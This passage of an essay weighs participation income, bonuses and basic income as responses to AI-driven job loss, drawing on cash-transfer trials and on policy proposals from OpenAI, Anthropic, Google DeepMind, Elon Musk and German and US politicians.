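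Another argument, based on motivation, has more support in the evidence. Retirees volunteer more in countries where volunteering is common, and many people do things for others because somebody expects them to. A formal duty might create that expectation among people who no longer have colleagues or a boss. But it might also undermine it, because people who know that their income depends on a stamped form may come to see helping at the food bank as another bureaucratic requirement.

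Opponents who call such duties coercive object to the power they give enforcers. Under a participation income, an official would decide whether looking after a confused uncle was useful enough to count, much as English magistrates once decided who got poor relief. Charities would gain power too, since a volunteer who fell out with the manager could lose the income that pays the rent. Kasy and Lehner's point about bargaining with employers would apply to charities as well.

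Atkinson's broad list is the best defence against this objection, because nearly everyone would qualify without changing what they do, but for the same reason it won't lead to much extra help. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argue in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007) that strict checks on unpaid activity would be expensive and would shut out people who deserve the payment, while loose checks would leave something close to a basic income with more paperwork.

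If 8,000 of the imagined town's 10,000 adults had to contribute 5 hours a week, somebody would have to find 40,000 hours of useful activity a week, almost five times what the town volunteers now. With one organiser for every 20 people, running the participation income would take 400 organisers, which would be a sizeable job programme in itself.

A bonus avoids much of the coercion. Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, proposes monthly payments for displaced workers who have used up their unemployment insurance, with higher payments for those who choose to work in understaffed fields such as child care, elder care and ecosystem restoration. Those who decline such work would still receive the basic payment. Honours alone cost less but don't ensure that the work gets done, since many English gentlemen accepted the honour of being a magistrate and then never sat in court.

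The refugee experiment suggests that the missing element was a task that somebody else organised and checked. The workers there had one, and they finished the unpaid week without any threat of losing money. On this evidence, a secure payment with an open offer of organised roles seems likely to work better than a requirement, though some people would still do nothing for others.

### What AI companies propose

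OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a public wealth fund that would give all citizens a share in AI-driven growth, safety nets that expand automatically when disruption passes a threshold, and more jobs in care, education and community services. It also includes direct support that recognises caregiving as economically valuable work. Firms would turn productivity gains into higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the full paper suggests pilots of a 32-hour week.

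OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, founded OpenResearch, the organization behind the Illinois and Texas trial, which is the largest recent one in the United States. CBS News' *Here's what a Sam Altman-backed basic income experiment found* recounts that in 2016 he wanted to know whether people given free cash would play video games or create new things, and whether they would be happy and fulfilled. The trial's results were unexciting on both questions and gave little comfort to supporters of basic income, which is some reassurance that Altman's views did not shape them.

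Altman has since become less enthusiastic about the idea. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the change to an interview on 30 April 2026, in which he still called a fixed payment useful in some ways. According to a newsletter by Weeks, he now prefers what he calls "collective ownership" of computing power or company shares. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind would make citizens dependent on companies.

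Altman's proposal assumes that people will treat a stake differently from a cheque. If the stake pays out cash, the evidence gives little reason to think so, since Swedish lottery winners cut back on work about as much whether they got a lump sum or monthly payments. A stake in computing power is different because people would have to use it or sell it. The cash trial is still discouraging, because its recipients became more interested in starting businesses but did not clearly start more of them. Cheap AI might make starting a business easier, but nobody has tested this.

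Anthropic's recommendations depend on how high unemployment rises. At about 5 percent, it would expand publicly seeded investment accounts for individuals, and at about 10 percent it would extend unemployment insurance. If unemployment passed historical peaks, it would consider a universal basic income, public wealth funds that invest in AI, and higher taxes on capital gains, though it doesn't yet advocate any of them. It would also spend public money on care and community work, partly to keep jobs available for people who want them. Anthropic admits that this reason rests on a value judgment, "that work confers something income alone does not".

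The evidence makes that judgment easier to defend than Anthropic suggests, at least for people who have been out of work for a long time. But if owners of individual accounts turned against wealth taxes, as Swedish lottery winners did, support could weaken for the capital taxes that other parts of the plan may need. Modest accounts would have little effect on that support, though accounts large enough to live on might reduce it.

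In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that meaning, purpose and agency ultimately matter more than income, but that society as a whole has to work them out and policy can't address them directly. He thinks policy can give society time by slowing job losses and supporting people financially. But some policies have already done more than that. Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when the pension system reclassified them as retired, and the Marienthal guarantee raised participants' sense of social recognition. Policy can affect whether neighbours regard a person as a failure and whether anyone expects them somewhere during the week, even if it can't tell them what to live for.

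In its policy announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic commits $200 million to trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million to a fellowship for people early in their careers. The fellowship resembles civic service, since its members are meant to extend the benefits of AI to communities. The trial money could pay for the missing experiment on whether long-term unemployed people need a job or only an organised role.

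Economists at Google DeepMind have compared policies more systematically. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up across different futures. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly any mental task.) A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses 24 measures with an automated method and recommends starting from a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy.

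A negative income tax suits a period in which most people can still find work because, unlike older welfare programmes, it always leaves people better off when they earn more. In a world almost without labour, there would be little work left to encourage, and the policy would amount to a guaranteed income for most people. The timing of that change therefore matters. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that it depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on how skilled each one is.

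Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, predicts that work will be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in 10 or 15. He also says there will be "universal high income" and people will have no need to save (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He wants the government to fund this income, according to *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026).

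Musk treats income as nearly the whole problem, but most lottery winners who kept their jobs probably valued work for more than the money. His remark about saving also doesn't fit well with the German trial, where savings may partly explain why recipients stayed happier after the payments ended. Savings give people security that doesn't depend on anyone else's decisions, and people who live on a government payment might want that even if the payment is high.

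### What governments say

Governments have been more cautious than the companies. At a digital summit in November 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he had always had reservations about a basic income and saw many disadvantages. But Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports that he also expected AI to change work so fundamentally that such questions would need thought in the coming years. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, still considers a basic income a possible response to AI's disruption of the labour market, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026).

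U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold stock in AI companies. Schena (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans agreed that the companies should have to hand over half of their stock to such a fund. Respondents were judging who should own the gains, so the survey is little evidence of how they would live on a dividend.

Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, cites a milder forecast than Musk's. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, while a similar number of new ones may appear. In that future, a basic income would support people between jobs. The existing trials are a fairly good guide to this, because they also paid people for a few years while there was still work to return to.
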